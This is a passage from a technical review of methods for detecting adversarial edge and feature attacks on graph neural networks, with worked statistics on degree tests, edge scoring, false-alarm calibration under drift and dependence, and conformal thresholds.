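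These results show that the repairs are useful, but they don't measure the detector's recall or false-positive rate. A method that deletes many genuine edges along with the adversarial ones can still improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy after repair improved when they used trajectories from deeper layers, which is consistent with the result for images, where late layers were the most informative.

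### Gaussians inside the model

Robust GCN, a defence from 2019, also uses Gaussians, representing each node's hidden features by a mean and variance instead of a single vector. The variances are meant to absorb the effect of adversarial changes so that predictions remain correct. Robust GCN doesn't compare these Gaussians with a clean reference or flag perturbed inputs, and a large variance on one node doesn't by itself show that the node was perturbed.

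It also gave little protection in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Under the same Metattack poisoning, its accuracy on Cora was 59.0%, the same as an ordinary GCN's. Its accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than the GCN's on Citeseer and PubMed, and about six points higher on Polblogs.

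## Do degrees and other structural statistics reveal an attack?

The detectors described so far need node features, a trained GNN or both. Structural statistics need only the edges, so a defender can compute them before running any model. The simplest is the degree distribution, since adding or deleting an edge changes the degrees of two nodes.

### Comparing degree histograms

If $n_k$ of a graph's $N$ nodes have degree $k$, the degree distribution is $p_k=n_k/N$. A detector computes the corresponding shares $q_k$ for a clean reference and applies the discrete KL formula, with smoothing for degrees that never occur in the reference.

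Adding a single edge barely changes a graph's degree distribution. Suppose 400 of a graph's 2,810 nodes have degree 3 and 300 have degree 4. An attacker who links two of the degree-3 nodes changes these counts to 398 and 302, and the KL divergence between the original and altered distributions is about 0.000004 nats. Two clean graphs of this size, with degrees drawn independently from the same distribution over 20 values, would have an average divergence of about 0.007 nats, more than a thousand times as much.

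An attacker can also leave every degree unchanged. Suppose three biology papers, B1, B2 and B3, all link to each other, and three physics papers, P1, P2 and P3, do the same, so every paper has degree 2. The attacker deletes the edges B1–B2 and P1–P2 and adds B1–P1 and B2–P2. Every paper still has degree 2, so the KL divergence between the degree distributions before and after the attack is zero. But a third of the edges now cross between fields, and four of the six papers have one neighbour from each field.

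A defender with an earlier copy of the same graph could find these changes by comparing the two edge lists, without any statistic. Degree tests are useful when the reference differs from the suspect graph for legitimate reasons, for example because the network has grown since last month. The natural differences between clean graphs then determine how small an attack the test can detect.

### The test that Nettack already passes

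Nettack limits its own effect on the degree distribution with a likelihood-ratio test. Zügner and colleagues assume that degrees follow a power law, $p(d)\propto d^{-\alpha}$, and estimate the exponent from the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least $d_{\min}$:

$$\alpha\approx1+n\left[\sum_{i}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

They fit one power law to the original degrees, one to the degrees after the attack, and one to both sets combined. If $l$ is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

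$$\Lambda=2\,l(\text{original})+2\,l(\text{attacked})-2\,l(\text{combined}).$$

A large $\Lambda$ means that two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one. For large independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Nettack makes only edits that keep $\Lambda$ below about 0.004.

This limit is very strict. A conventional test with a 5% false-positive rate rejects the shared power law only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for manipulation would worry more about missing it than about false alarms, so they chose the value that 95% of clean pairs would exceed.

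Suppose 2,000 nodes count towards the fit, the exponent is 2.5, and the attacker adds edges between separate pairs of degree-5 nodes. Under the usual continuous approximation to the power law, the limit of 0.004 allows about seven such edges, while the conventional test would need more than 200 to raise an alarm. (The paper prints the log-likelihood with a plus sign before the sum of log-degrees, where a power law needs a minus, so code that follows the printed formula will give different values.)

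A detector that uses $\Lambda$ to compare a graph with the original therefore misses every Nettack graph if its threshold is above 0.004. With a lower threshold, it flags at least 95% of independently drawn clean graphs.

### Degree divergence in graph classification

*Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses KL divergence between degree distributions to check that an attack is hard to notice. The models under attack classify whole graphs, such as molecules. They score the nodes and keep only those with the highest scores. The attack edits edges to lower the scores of the nodes that the model would otherwise keep, so that the model keeps the wrong ones.

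Tang and colleagues attacked 5% of the nodes in each graph and compared the degree distributions and two other structural measures before and after the attack. One measure comes from the Louvain method, which divides a graph into communities. The other, global reaching centrality, measures how hierarchical a graph is. The p-values come from t-tests comparing original and attacked graphs, and the accuracy is that of the model used to design the attack.

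| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Mean degree KL (nats) | p-value, communities | p-value, hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DD | 76.8% → 49.6% | 0.0076 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mutagenicity | 74.0% → 49.0% | 0.051 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0015 |
| ER_MD | 76.1% → 68.9% | 0.000001 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| DHFR | 71.4% → 63.6% | 0.050 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| AIDS | 97.5% → 70.5% | 0.046 | 0.0031 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
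| BZR | 82.5% → 75.0% | 0.077 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

Tang and colleagues treat the low divergences as a sign that the attacked graphs resemble the originals, but these values mean little without the divergence between pairs of clean graphs, which they don't report. If two clean graphs each had 30 nodes and four possible degrees, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.1 nats, more than any value in the table. The divergences also vary widely on DD, where the standard deviation is 0.035, over four times the mean, so a few graphs must have changed much more than the rest. On ER_MD the standard deviation is only 0.000000003, so nearly every pair has the same divergence, which looks more like the effect of a smoothing constant than a real difference.

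The other two measures differ significantly on every dataset, but a small p-value for a group of graphs doesn't mean that a detector could recognise one attacked graph. If the Mutagenicity test compared the 434 test graphs with their attacked versions as independent groups, a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would correspond to a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores were also normally distributed, the AUC would be only 0.61. The same calculation for global reaching centrality, the hierarchy measure, gives an AUC of about 0.96 on DHFR, which has 47 test graphs. Global reaching centrality might therefore work as a detector on some kinds of graph, but nobody has measured its recall at a fixed false-positive rate in these experiments.

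### What is wrong with the usual noticeability tests

Researchers who design attacks often use a structural test to argue that their changes are unnoticeable. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four of these tests. One is the likelihood-ratio test from Nettack. The others apply the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to one of these quantities:

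- the degree of each node;
- its clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of its neighbours that link to each other;
- its homophily, measured as the cosine similarity between its features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features.

The tests can give different results. In the six-paper example, every clustering coefficient falls from 1 to 0, so the KS statistic for clustering is 1, its maximum, while the KS statistic for degrees is 0.

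Jo and colleagues first asked whether an attacker could lower these scores without weakening the attack much. On Cora, they used PGD, a gradient-based attack, to generate four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed. For each test, they added the candidates that raised its score least, one at a time, until they reached the budget. This reduced the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy, and became slightly stronger when the attacker evaded the clustering test or the likelihood-ratio test.

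They also measured how many edges such an attacker could add before each test detected the attack. The scores stayed near zero until the added edges reached 5% to 12% of the original number. No test reached significance at the 5% level when fewer than 10% were added, and 10% is over 500 edges on Cora.

The size of the graph explains much of this. Cora has 2,708 nodes, and at this sample size the KS statistic is significant only above about 0.037. For the degree distribution to reach that threshold, about 100 more nodes must move above some degree than move below it. One edge can move at most two nodes past the same degree, so an attack with fewer than about 50 edges can't trigger the test wherever the edges are placed, and targeted attacks usually need far fewer.

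### Scoring single edges

Jo and colleagues propose a learned measure, HideNSeek, which scores every edge instead of summarising the whole graph. Its edge scorer, LEO, combines three estimates of how likely an edge is to be genuine. One comes from an ordinary GNN, one from a GNN that first infers a new set of edges, and one from the similarity of the two endpoints. LEO learns how much weight to give each estimate for each pair of nodes.

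LEO trains on the suspect graph itself and doesn't need a clean one. It treats every edge as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative examples. Some of the positive examples are attack edges, so in each training round LEO leaves out the edges with the lowest scores. This works only if attack edges resemble random pairs more than genuine edges do.

HideNSeek then computes the AUC of LEO's scores for separating the original edges from the added ones. A higher AUC means a more noticeable attack. Computing the AUC requires knowing which edges the attacker added, so HideNSeek can evaluate an attack but can't detect one. A defender can use only LEO's ranking of the edges.

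In tests with five attacks on six graphs, where each attack added or changed 10% of the edges, LEO had the highest AUC in 23 of 28 cases. The eleven other methods included classifiers based on degrees, clustering or homophily alone. The table compares LEO with these three classifiers and with plain cosine similarity of node features. The Structack attack links nodes with low centrality and little structural similarity.

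| Graph and attack | Degrees | Clustering | Homophily | Cosine similarity | LEO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, PGD | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Cora, Structack | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Cora, Metattack | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Chameleon, PGD | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Chameleon, Structack | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

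Degrees can therefore reveal an attack if the detector uses the degrees of each edge's endpoints rather than the overall degree histogram. On Chameleon, where neighbours tend to differ, the degree classifier almost matches LEO against Metattack and beats it against PGD, while feature similarity performs close to chance. On Cora, degrees barely help to detect Metattack's edges, and feature similarity works much better.

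The pattern isn't stable enough for a fixed rule. On LastFMAsia, a social network, the degree classifier had an AUC of 0.81 against randomly added edges but only 0.25 against PGD, meaning it usually ranked PGD's edges as safer than genuine ones. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether a high score indicates an adversarial edge or a genuine one.

Even with an AUC of 0.87, LEO raises many false alarms. Under the same normal approximation as for GFT, it would detect about 49% of attack edges at a 5% false-positive rate. On Cora, with 528 attack edges, LEO would flag about 260 of them along with 264 genuine edges. With only 53 attack edges and the same AUC, it would flag 26 of them but still flag 264 genuine edges, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

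HideNSeek gave a substantial score when only 2% of the edges were adversarial, while the four older tests mostly stayed near zero. Its score is an AUC, which doesn't depend on the ratio of attack edges to genuine ones and can be high even for a single attack edge. HideNSeek therefore avoids the dilution that affects whole-graph tests, but only by using information that a defender doesn't have.

HideNSeek was also harder to evade. Jo and colleagues define a bypass rate, roughly the share of a measure's score that an attacker can remove without weakening the attack. HideNSeek's rate was about 28% to 85% lower than the next-best measure's, depending on the graph. But the attacker in this experiment could choose only the order in which to add a fixed set of PGD edges, because Jo and colleagues found it too slow to generate new edges for each budget. A stronger attacker might do better.

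They apply the same idea to node features, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. On Cora, the autoencoder separated Metattack's feature changes from genuine features with an AUC of about 0.94, while a score based on Nettack's rule for plausible features reached only 0.72 to 0.77. Nettack's rule is therefore a weak test of what a defender could notice, for features as well as degrees.

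Other edge detectors differ from LEO mainly in how they learn what an adversarial edge looks like. *EDoG* (2022) trains a graph generator on small samples of the suspect graph and combines it with link prediction to find edges that don't fit. Sampling helps because when an attack is small, a small sample often contains no adversarial edges. If 5 of 5,000 edges are adversarial, a random sample of 100 edges has at most a 10% chance of containing any. With 250 adversarial edges, a sample of that size contains five on average, so for large attacks EDoG first removes outliers. Its reported AUC was above 0.8 against four attacks it had not seen in training.

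GOOD-AT, from *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024), instead generates adversarial edges during training and teaches a detector to treat them as out of distribution, meaning unlike the original graph's edges. These edges are more realistic than LEO's random pairs, since attackers don't choose edges at random. But the detector may work less well on attacks that differ from those used in training. The published results for the three methods use different graphs and attacks, so they don't show which method detects adversarial edges best.

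### Matrix rank, singular values and feature differences

Some purification methods look for an attack in the adjacency matrix as a whole. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TopFeaRe*, measured how Metattack changes three properties of Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer:

- The rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, rose as the attacker changed more edges.
- The singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in the matrix, also rose, especially those in the middle of the range.
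- The differences between the features of linked nodes shifted towards larger values.

The rise in rank makes sense because nodes with the same neighbours have identical rows, and an added edge can make these rows different. In a star with one hub and four outer nodes, for example, the outer nodes have the same row and the matrix has rank 2. Linking two outer nodes raises the rank to 4.

Fan and colleagues present these results as trends and give no threshold or false-positive rate. A citation network also gains edges and rows as it grows, so a defender would need to know how much its rank normally changes.

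An attack can also leave the rank and singular values unchanged. In the six-paper example, the adjacency matrix has rank 6 and singular values 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 before and after the attacker swaps the edges. Comparing the features of linked papers would reveal the attack, because two of the six edges now join papers with different vocabularies.

TopFeaRe uses these observations to repair a graph. It scores each pair of nodes by a weighted sum of the similarity between their features and the similarity between the sets of nodes within two steps of each. It then removes the edges with the lowest scores, but restores an edge if removing it lowers a measure of how strongly its endpoints connect to their neighbours. Fan and colleagues derive this measure by modelling the graph as a dynamical system that should settle into a stable state.

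When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN reached 79.2% accuracy after this repair, compared with 62.8% when the defender rebuilt the graph from its largest singular values and 59.2% when the defender removed only edges between nodes with dissimilar features. The repair also removes edges from a clean graph, so the number of edges it removes is not evidence of an attack. Fan and colleagues found that the repair slightly improved accuracy on the clean graph.

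### KL divergence as a repair tool

In *Entropy defense-by-restore*, Lai and Zhou (2025) use KL divergence between structural distributions to decide which edges to prune and where to add new ones. Their method, Entropy Defense, compares pairs of nodes within the suspect graph, so it needs no clean reference.

For each node, the method lists the degrees of the node and its neighbours, divides them by their total, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. In Lai and Zhou's example, a node of degree 4 has neighbours with degrees 1, 4, 3 and 5. The total is 17, so the distribution is (5/17, 4/17, 4/17, 3/17, 1/17). Each entry is one node's share of the total degree, so the distribution is not a degree histogram.

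The structural difference between two nodes is the symmetrised KL divergence of their lists. If the lists have different lengths, the method truncates the longer one to match the shorter. The truncated list no longer sums to one, so the divergence in one direction can be negative. For example, a node whose only neighbour has degree 5 has the distribution (5/6, 1/6). Comparing it with the first two entries of the longer list gives −0.23 in one direction and 0.81 in the other. The sum of the two directions is never negative, so it still works as a dissimilarity score, but it isn't a true KL divergence.

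The method rescales these differences into similarities between 0 and 1 and uses them in two ways:

1. It adds up each node's similarities to its neighbours and adds edges for the nodes with the lowest totals.
2. It ignores an edge during message passing if both its structural similarity and a learned score based on the features fall below preset thresholds.

The totals in the first step tend to be lowest for nodes with few neighbours, because each neighbour contributes at most 1. Lai and Zhou want to strengthen these nodes because they are the easiest to attack, but a low total doesn't show that anyone has attacked them. The defender also chooses in advance what share of nodes will get new edges, so the method adds edges to a clean graph too.

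Entropy Defense raised a GCN's accuracy under direct Nettack attacks from 18.0% to 74.4% on Cora and from 11.0% to 72.3% on Cora-ML. GNNGuard, the defence it builds on, reached 70.8% and 69.4%. Each test used 40 target nodes, so Entropy Defense's lead over GNNGuard is between one and two nodes. Its lead on Cora was larger for targets with one or two neighbours (71.0% against 61.0%), which supports the idea of adding edges to nodes that have few. GNNGuard did slightly better for Cora-ML targets with more than ten neighbours.

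These accuracies reflect the feature scores, the pruning and the new edges together, so they don't show how much the KL divergence contributes. It would contribute nothing in the six-paper example, where every node has the distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) before and after the attack.

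## When is the false-alarm rate the one the threshold promises?

A defender who sets a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate relies on a model of how scores are distributed on clean graphs. If that model is wrong, the real rate can be several times higher than 5%. It can also be much lower, and then the detector misses attacks it could have caught.

### Sampling error

An estimated KL divergence is positive even when nothing has changed, because a batch never has exactly the mean and covariance of the distribution it comes from. Suppose the defender knows the clean mean and covariance, and a batch contains $n$ independent nodes with $d$ Gaussian features. If $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Gaussian formula applied to the batch's mean and covariance, then for large $n$, approximately,

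$$2n\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\sim\chi^2_f,\qquad f=\frac{d(d+3)}{2}.$$

The left side is the likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether the batch comes from the clean distribution. The chi-squared distribution has $f = d + d(d+1)/2$ degrees of freedom, one for each mean and each distinct entry of the covariance matrix. Its mean is $f$, so clean batches have an average divergence of about $d(d+3)/(4n)$.

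With 10 features and 100 nodes, that is 65/200, or about 0.33 nats. An attack that moves one feature by half a standard deviation adds only 0.125 nats. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.42 nats, and it applies only to batches of this size. A defender who used it on clean batches of 50 nodes would flag nearly all of them.

The chi-squared approximation also gets worse as the number of features, $d$, grows. *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2020) proves that the approximation holds only if $d$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. In the paper's simulations, with $n$ from 100 to 5,000, the false-positive rate started to rise when $d$ reached about $\sqrt n$. The table applies the paper's formulas to batches of 100 nodes.

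| Features | Average clean KL, chi-squared | Average clean KL, more accurate | Real rate at a nominal 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 8% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 21% |
| 50 | 6.63 | 8.2 | over 99% |

A simple remedy is the Bartlett correction, which multiplies the statistic by $1-\frac{2d^2+9d+11}{6n(d+3)}$ before comparing it with the chi-squared threshold. For 20 features and 100 nodes, this brings the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. According to He and colleagues, the corrected version works when $d$ is small compared with $n^{2/3}$, which is about 22 for 100 nodes. For larger $d$, *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Likelihood Ratio Tests for High-Dimensional Normal Distributions* (Jiang and Yang, 2013) derives a normal approximation whose mean and variance depend on the ratio of features to nodes. In the paper's simulations, this approximation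 fitted better as the number of features approached the sample size.

No correction helps once $d$ reaches $n$, because the sample covariance is singular and the test is undefined. A graph with 3,000 papers and a vocabulary of 3,700 words has this problem even if the defender uses every node. Shrinkage makes the divergence finite, but the result no longer follows the chi-squared formula.

The defender also has to estimate the clean mean and covariance. If the estimates come from $m$ nodes, the average divergence of clean batches grows by a factor of about $1+n/m$, so it roughly doubles when the reference sample is the same size as the batch. Setting the threshold from the scores of clean batches of the same size accounts for all of these effects, but requires many of them. With only 20 batches, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the highest one or two scores.

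### Heavy tails and sparse features

Many detectors fit a normal distribution to clean scores and read the threshold from its upper tail. If the scores instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a threshold set for 1% false alarms gives about 1.9%, and one set for 0.1% gives about 0.6%. A threshold set for 5% gives 4.9%, so a defender who checks only that one would miss that the 0.1% threshold raises about six times as many false alarms as intended.

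Heavy-tailed features raise the false-alarm rate, and more data doesn't fix this. The Gaussian KL formula compares the batch's variance with the clean variance, and the variance of a Laplace sample fluctuates more than that of a normal one. For a single feature, $2n$ times the covariance term averages 2.5 on clean Laplace data instead of 1. A test on this term with a nominal 5% rate therefore flags about 22% of large clean batches.

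Word features depart even further from a Gaussian. Suppose each of 1,000 independent words occurs in 1% of clean abstracts. A word that is present lies about ten standard deviations from its mean and adds 99 to the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$, while an absent word adds almost nothing. $D^2$ therefore depends only on how many of the words an abstract contains. It is about 1,000 for ten words and 1,099 for eleven. The 5% threshold for 1,000 Gaussian features is 1,075, so the detector flags every paper with eleven or more of the words, which is 42% of clean papers.

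Errors in the tail matter more when a detector runs several tests. Ten independent tests at 5% each, such as one per class, together flag 40% of clean batches, while running each at 0.5% keeps the total near 5%. But if the scores follow a Laplace distribution, a threshold set for 0.5% under a Gaussian assumption gives each test a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, and the ten together flag about 12% of clean batches.

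### Nodes that share inputs

The calculations so far treat nodes as independent, but a GNN mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. Suppose two linked nodes have no neighbours in common, and each averages its own features with those of its three neighbours, including the other linked node. The two averages then share two of their four inputs, so the representations have a correlation of 0.5 even if all the raw features are independent.

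Much weaker correlations matter when there are many nodes. If every pair in a batch has correlation $\rho$ and each node has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the batch mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

With 100 nodes and a pairwise correlation of $\rho=0.05$, the variance of the batch mean is almost six times its value under independence. A two-sided test of the mean with a nominal 5% rate then flags about 42% of clean batches. The batch provides as much information about the mean as about 17 independent nodes, and adding more nodes with the same correlation could never raise that number above 20.

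The same problem arises in other fields. Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, show that ignoring social ties between subjects in a health study makes variance estimates too small and can produce spurious associations. In the simulations of *Least Squares Inference for Data with Network Dependency* (2024), false positives rose for the two variables that aligned with the network's structure and stayed near the intended rate for a third. This is a problem for detectors that use hidden representations, because averaging over neighbours aligns those representations with the network by design.

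Shuffling or resampling individual nodes destroys the dependence and so gives a threshold that is too low. Kernel tests that rely on shuffling have the same weakness. Block resampling keeps neighbouring nodes together:

1. Run the GNN on the whole clean graph, so that every node keeps its real neighbours.
2. Divide the graph into connected blocks, such as communities.
3. Draw whole blocks at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the suspect batch.
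4. Compute the sample's divergence from the clean reference.
5. Repeat this about 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

The blocks must be wide enough to contain most of the dependence between nodes. With a two-layer GNN, nodes up to four steps apart can share an input. But larger blocks leave fewer to draw from. For example, a graph the size of Cora yields only 27 blocks of 100 nodes.

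The resampled batches should also resemble the suspect batch. If the suspects all belong to one community, samples that each combine blocks from ten communities vary too little, and the threshold is again too low. The defender should instead compare the suspects with single connected regions of the same size.

### Attacked nodes in the reference

Poisoning can put attacked nodes into the data that the defender treats as clean, where they inflate the estimated variance in the direction of the attack. Suppose a clean feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and an attack moves nodes by three standard deviations. If 5% of the reference nodes are attacked, the estimated mean rises to 0.15 and the estimated standard deviation to 1.19. A two-sided test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate then flags only 2.1% of clean nodes, and its recall drops from 85% to 69%.

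An empirical threshold has a similar weakness. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider a reference set with $n_0$ clean and $n_1$ contaminated points, and a threshold that would give a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ if all of them were clean. They prove that

$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\big(1-\alpha-F_1\big),$$

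where $F_1$ is the expected share of contaminated points that score no higher than the threshold. A good detector gives most of these points high scores, so $F_1$ is small and the real rate is below $\alpha$. Their experiments on nine datasets showed this pattern.

Attacked nodes in the reference set lower recall, especially at strict thresholds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference nodes are attacked, and attacked nodes always score higher than clean ones. With a 1% target false-alarm rate, the detector flags a new node only if fewer than ten reference nodes score at least as high. A new attacked node is therefore flagged only if it ranks in the top ten of the 51 attacked nodes, which happens about 20% of the time. If every reference node were clean, the detector would flag every attacked node.

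An attacker who wanted to cause false alarms would add points with low scores instead. Even if all 50 contaminated points scored below the threshold, the bound limits the rise in the false-positive rate to about 5.3%, from 5%. The bound assumes that contamination doesn't affect the score itself, so it no longer applies if the attacker also poisons the model that produces the scores.

Deleting the most suspicious reference points can remove outliers, but it also removes genuine points. If a defender deletes the top 5% of an entirely clean reference and sets a 5% threshold on the rest, the actual false-alarm rate is almost 10%. Bashari and colleagues recommend checking the highest-scoring points by hand and deleting only confirmed outliers. In a citation network, that might mean checking 50 papers, which is feasible.

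### Drift

Even a clean reference becomes outdated. If a feature's mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation in a month, a one-sided test of the mean with a nominal 5% rate flags 26% of clean batches of 100 nodes and nearly every clean batch of 2,500. Larger batches reduce sampling error, which also makes the detector more sensitive to harmless change.

Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, propose a score that is less sensitive to drift. They use a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a neural network with one layer of hidden units that learns which inputs are typical and gives them a low free energy. A standard RBM looks only at a node's own features, so it treats any new kind of behaviour as suspicious. Their version adds the average features of the node's neighbours, which they call its context. The Context Boost score measures how much the context lowers the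 free energy:

$$\mathrm{CB}=\sum_j\big[s(a_j+g_j)-s(a_j)\big],\qquad s(x)=\ln(1+e^x).$$

Hidden unit $j$ receives input $a_j$ from the node's own features and input $g_j$ from the context. A learned gate can make $g_j$ small when the context is unlike those in the training data. If $a_j=1$, the score rises by 1.74 when $g_j=2$, stays the same when $g_j=0$, and falls by 1 when $g_j=-2$. The detector flags nodes that score below a threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of held-out nodes from a pool assumed to be legitimate fall below it.

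The score doesn't need homophily in every feature. If neighbours tend to differ on a feature, the method reverses that feature's sign in the context. It learns these signs from the features alone, so it needs no labels.

Bayram and Cordy prove that legitimate nodes have a higher average score than attacked ones under five assumptions:

- A legitimate node's features correlate positively with its sign-corrected context. The average cosine similarity was 0.30 on their graph of Ethereum wallets and 0.68 on their graph of Reddit users.
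- A fixed share of the hidden units often receives positive input from the features and the context together.
- The features and contexts have a bounded average size.
- An attacker's context can produce only a limited amount of positive input.
- For legitimate nodes, the gains from the units in the second assumption outweigh all losses by a fixed margin.

If this margin exceeds what the attacker's context can contribute, the gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. The defender can check most of these assumptions on clean data, but not the fourth, which concerns the attacker. The theorem's limits on false positives and misses can also be too loose to be useful, because its bound on the variance of the scores is 8,300 times the variance measured on the Ethereum graph.

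In the experiments, the attacker injects new nodes in four ways. Isolated injection gives a node fraudulent features and a random context, while feature camouflage gives it legitimate features instead. In the Sybil attack, the node links to a group of 50 fake accounts, and in relation camouflage it links to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes. The detector's AUC was at least 0.96 against all four attacks on both the Ethereum and Reddit graphs. Relation camouflage was the hardest to detect. At the 5% threshold, its recall was 97% on Ethereum and 88% on Reddit.

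To test the effect of drift, Bayram and Cordy changed the features in 20 small random steps and recomputed each node's context, keeping the model and threshold fixed. The table compares the results with those of a standard RBM and four other detectors. GraphSAGE is a GNN trained on labelled fraud, DOMINANT and GAD-NR flag nodes they reconstruct poorly, and signed cosine compares a node's features with its context. Recall is the average over the four attacks, measured before drift.

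| Detector | Ethereum: recall | Ethereum: false positives after drift | Reddit: recall | Reddit: false positives after drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context Boost | 99% | 5.2% | 96% | 8.4% |
| Standard RBM | 41% | 99.8% | 9% | 89.4% |
| Signed cosine | 18% | 7.7% | 86% | 33.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 89% | 5.6% | 6% | 5.0% |
| DOMINANT | 84% | 99.0% | 81% | 43.2% |
| GAD-NR | 53% | 3.4% | 67% | 5.4% |

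Context Boost is the only detector in the table that combines high recall with few false alarms on both graphs. Comparing it with the standard RBM shows how much the context contributes. But the false-positive rates of GraphSAGE and GAD-NR also stayed near 5%, so Context Boost is not the only detector that is stable under this kind of drift.

The simulated drift suits the method because features and contexts largely move together. When each node also drifted independently of its neighbours, the false-positive rate reached 13.2% on Reddit but only 6.2% on Ethereum. Changing the edges had a larger effect. Adding 10% more edges between nodes with a common neighbour raised the rate to about 13% on both graphs, and adding 50% more raised it to 37.3% on Ethereum and 34.6% on Reddit.

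Real drift had a milder effect than simulated drift. Bayram and Cordy trained the detector on Ethereum transactions up to the end of 2017 and applied it to each quarter of 2018. The graph grew by hundreds of thousands of edges per quarter, yet the false-positive rate fell from 5% to 3.1%. This is better evidence than the simulations, but it covers only one network over one year, and the test included only one attack, isolated injection.

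The proof of stability adds little to these measurements. It bounds the change in the average score, using the Wasserstein distance between successive distributions, but the false-positive rate depends on the 5% of legitimate nodes with the lowest scores. The bound is also very loose. After 20 steps on Ethereum, it allows the average to change by 29,151, while the observed change was 55.

If the threshold is outdated, the defender can recompute it from current unlabelled nodes. This restores the 5% rate by construction, but any attacked nodes in that sample count as clean. Bayram and Cordy tested such contamination by making 10% of the training and calibration data fraudulent. On Ethereum, the false-positive rate fell from 4.6% to 2.7% and recall against relation camouflage fell from 80.5% to 39.0%, the pattern Bashari and colleagues describe. On Reddit, both changed little.

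The recall figures need more caution than the false-positive rates because isolated injection and feature camouflage draw the context from random noise instead of computing it from real edges, which makes the nodes unusually easy to recognise. When Bayram and Cordy used the contexts of real fraudulent accounts, recall was 66% for phishing wallets and only 11% for banned Reddit users. On a graph of Yelp reviews, where fraudulent reviews fit their surroundings as well as honest ones do, the AUC was below 0.8 for three of the four attacks. The score can detect a newly injected node with unnatural surroundings but may miss an established account whose connections look normal.

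### Conformal calibration

A defender can set a threshold without assuming any distribution by ranking a new input among clean ones. Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, apply this idea, called conformal prediction, to whole graphs such as molecules:

1. Split the clean graphs into a training set and a calibration set.
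2. Make perturbed copies of the training graphs by adding Gaussian noise.
3. Train a GNN to tell the perturbed graphs from the clean ones, and use its output as the score.
4. Score the $q$ calibration graphs, which gives $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_q$, and score the new graph, which gives $\alpha_{q+1}$.
5. Compute a p-value for the new graph and flag it if the p-value is below the target rate $\varepsilon$.

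The p-value is

$$p=\frac{|\{i\le q:\alpha_i>\alpha_{q+1}\}|+\tau\,|\{i\le q:\alpha_i=\alpha_{q+1}\}|}{q+1},$$

where $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The more usual version, which Bashari and colleagues give, also counts the new input itself:

$$p=\frac{1+|\{i\le q:\alpha_i\ge\alpha_{q+1}\}|}{q+1}.$$

If three of 99 calibration graphs score at least as high as the new one, the second formula gives p = 4/100 and the detector flags the graph at the 5% level. The false-alarm rate is 5% because the detector flags only the top five of the 100 ranks, and a clean graph is equally likely to take any of them, whatever the distribution of the scores.

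The difference between the two formulas matters for small calibration sets. With 20 calibration graphs and a 5% target, the usual version flags a graph only if it scores higher than all 20, which happens to 1 in 21 clean graphs, or 4.8%. The printed formula also flags a graph that scores higher than all but one, which raises the false-alarm rate to 9.5%.

Ennadir and colleagues measured the false-positive rate on four sets of molecules and proteins, at two noise levels. It ranged from 2.7% to 6.3% with a 5% target, and from 6.3% to 11.3% with a 10% target. Rates slightly above the target don't contradict the theory, because the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and the test sets are finite.

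On test sets with equal numbers of clean and perturbed graphs, the detector's accuracy was between 82.9% and 96.1%. But the perturbations were again Gaussian noise, the kind used to train the score. The experiments included no optimised attack such as Nettack, so they don't show how well the detector would do against a real attacker.

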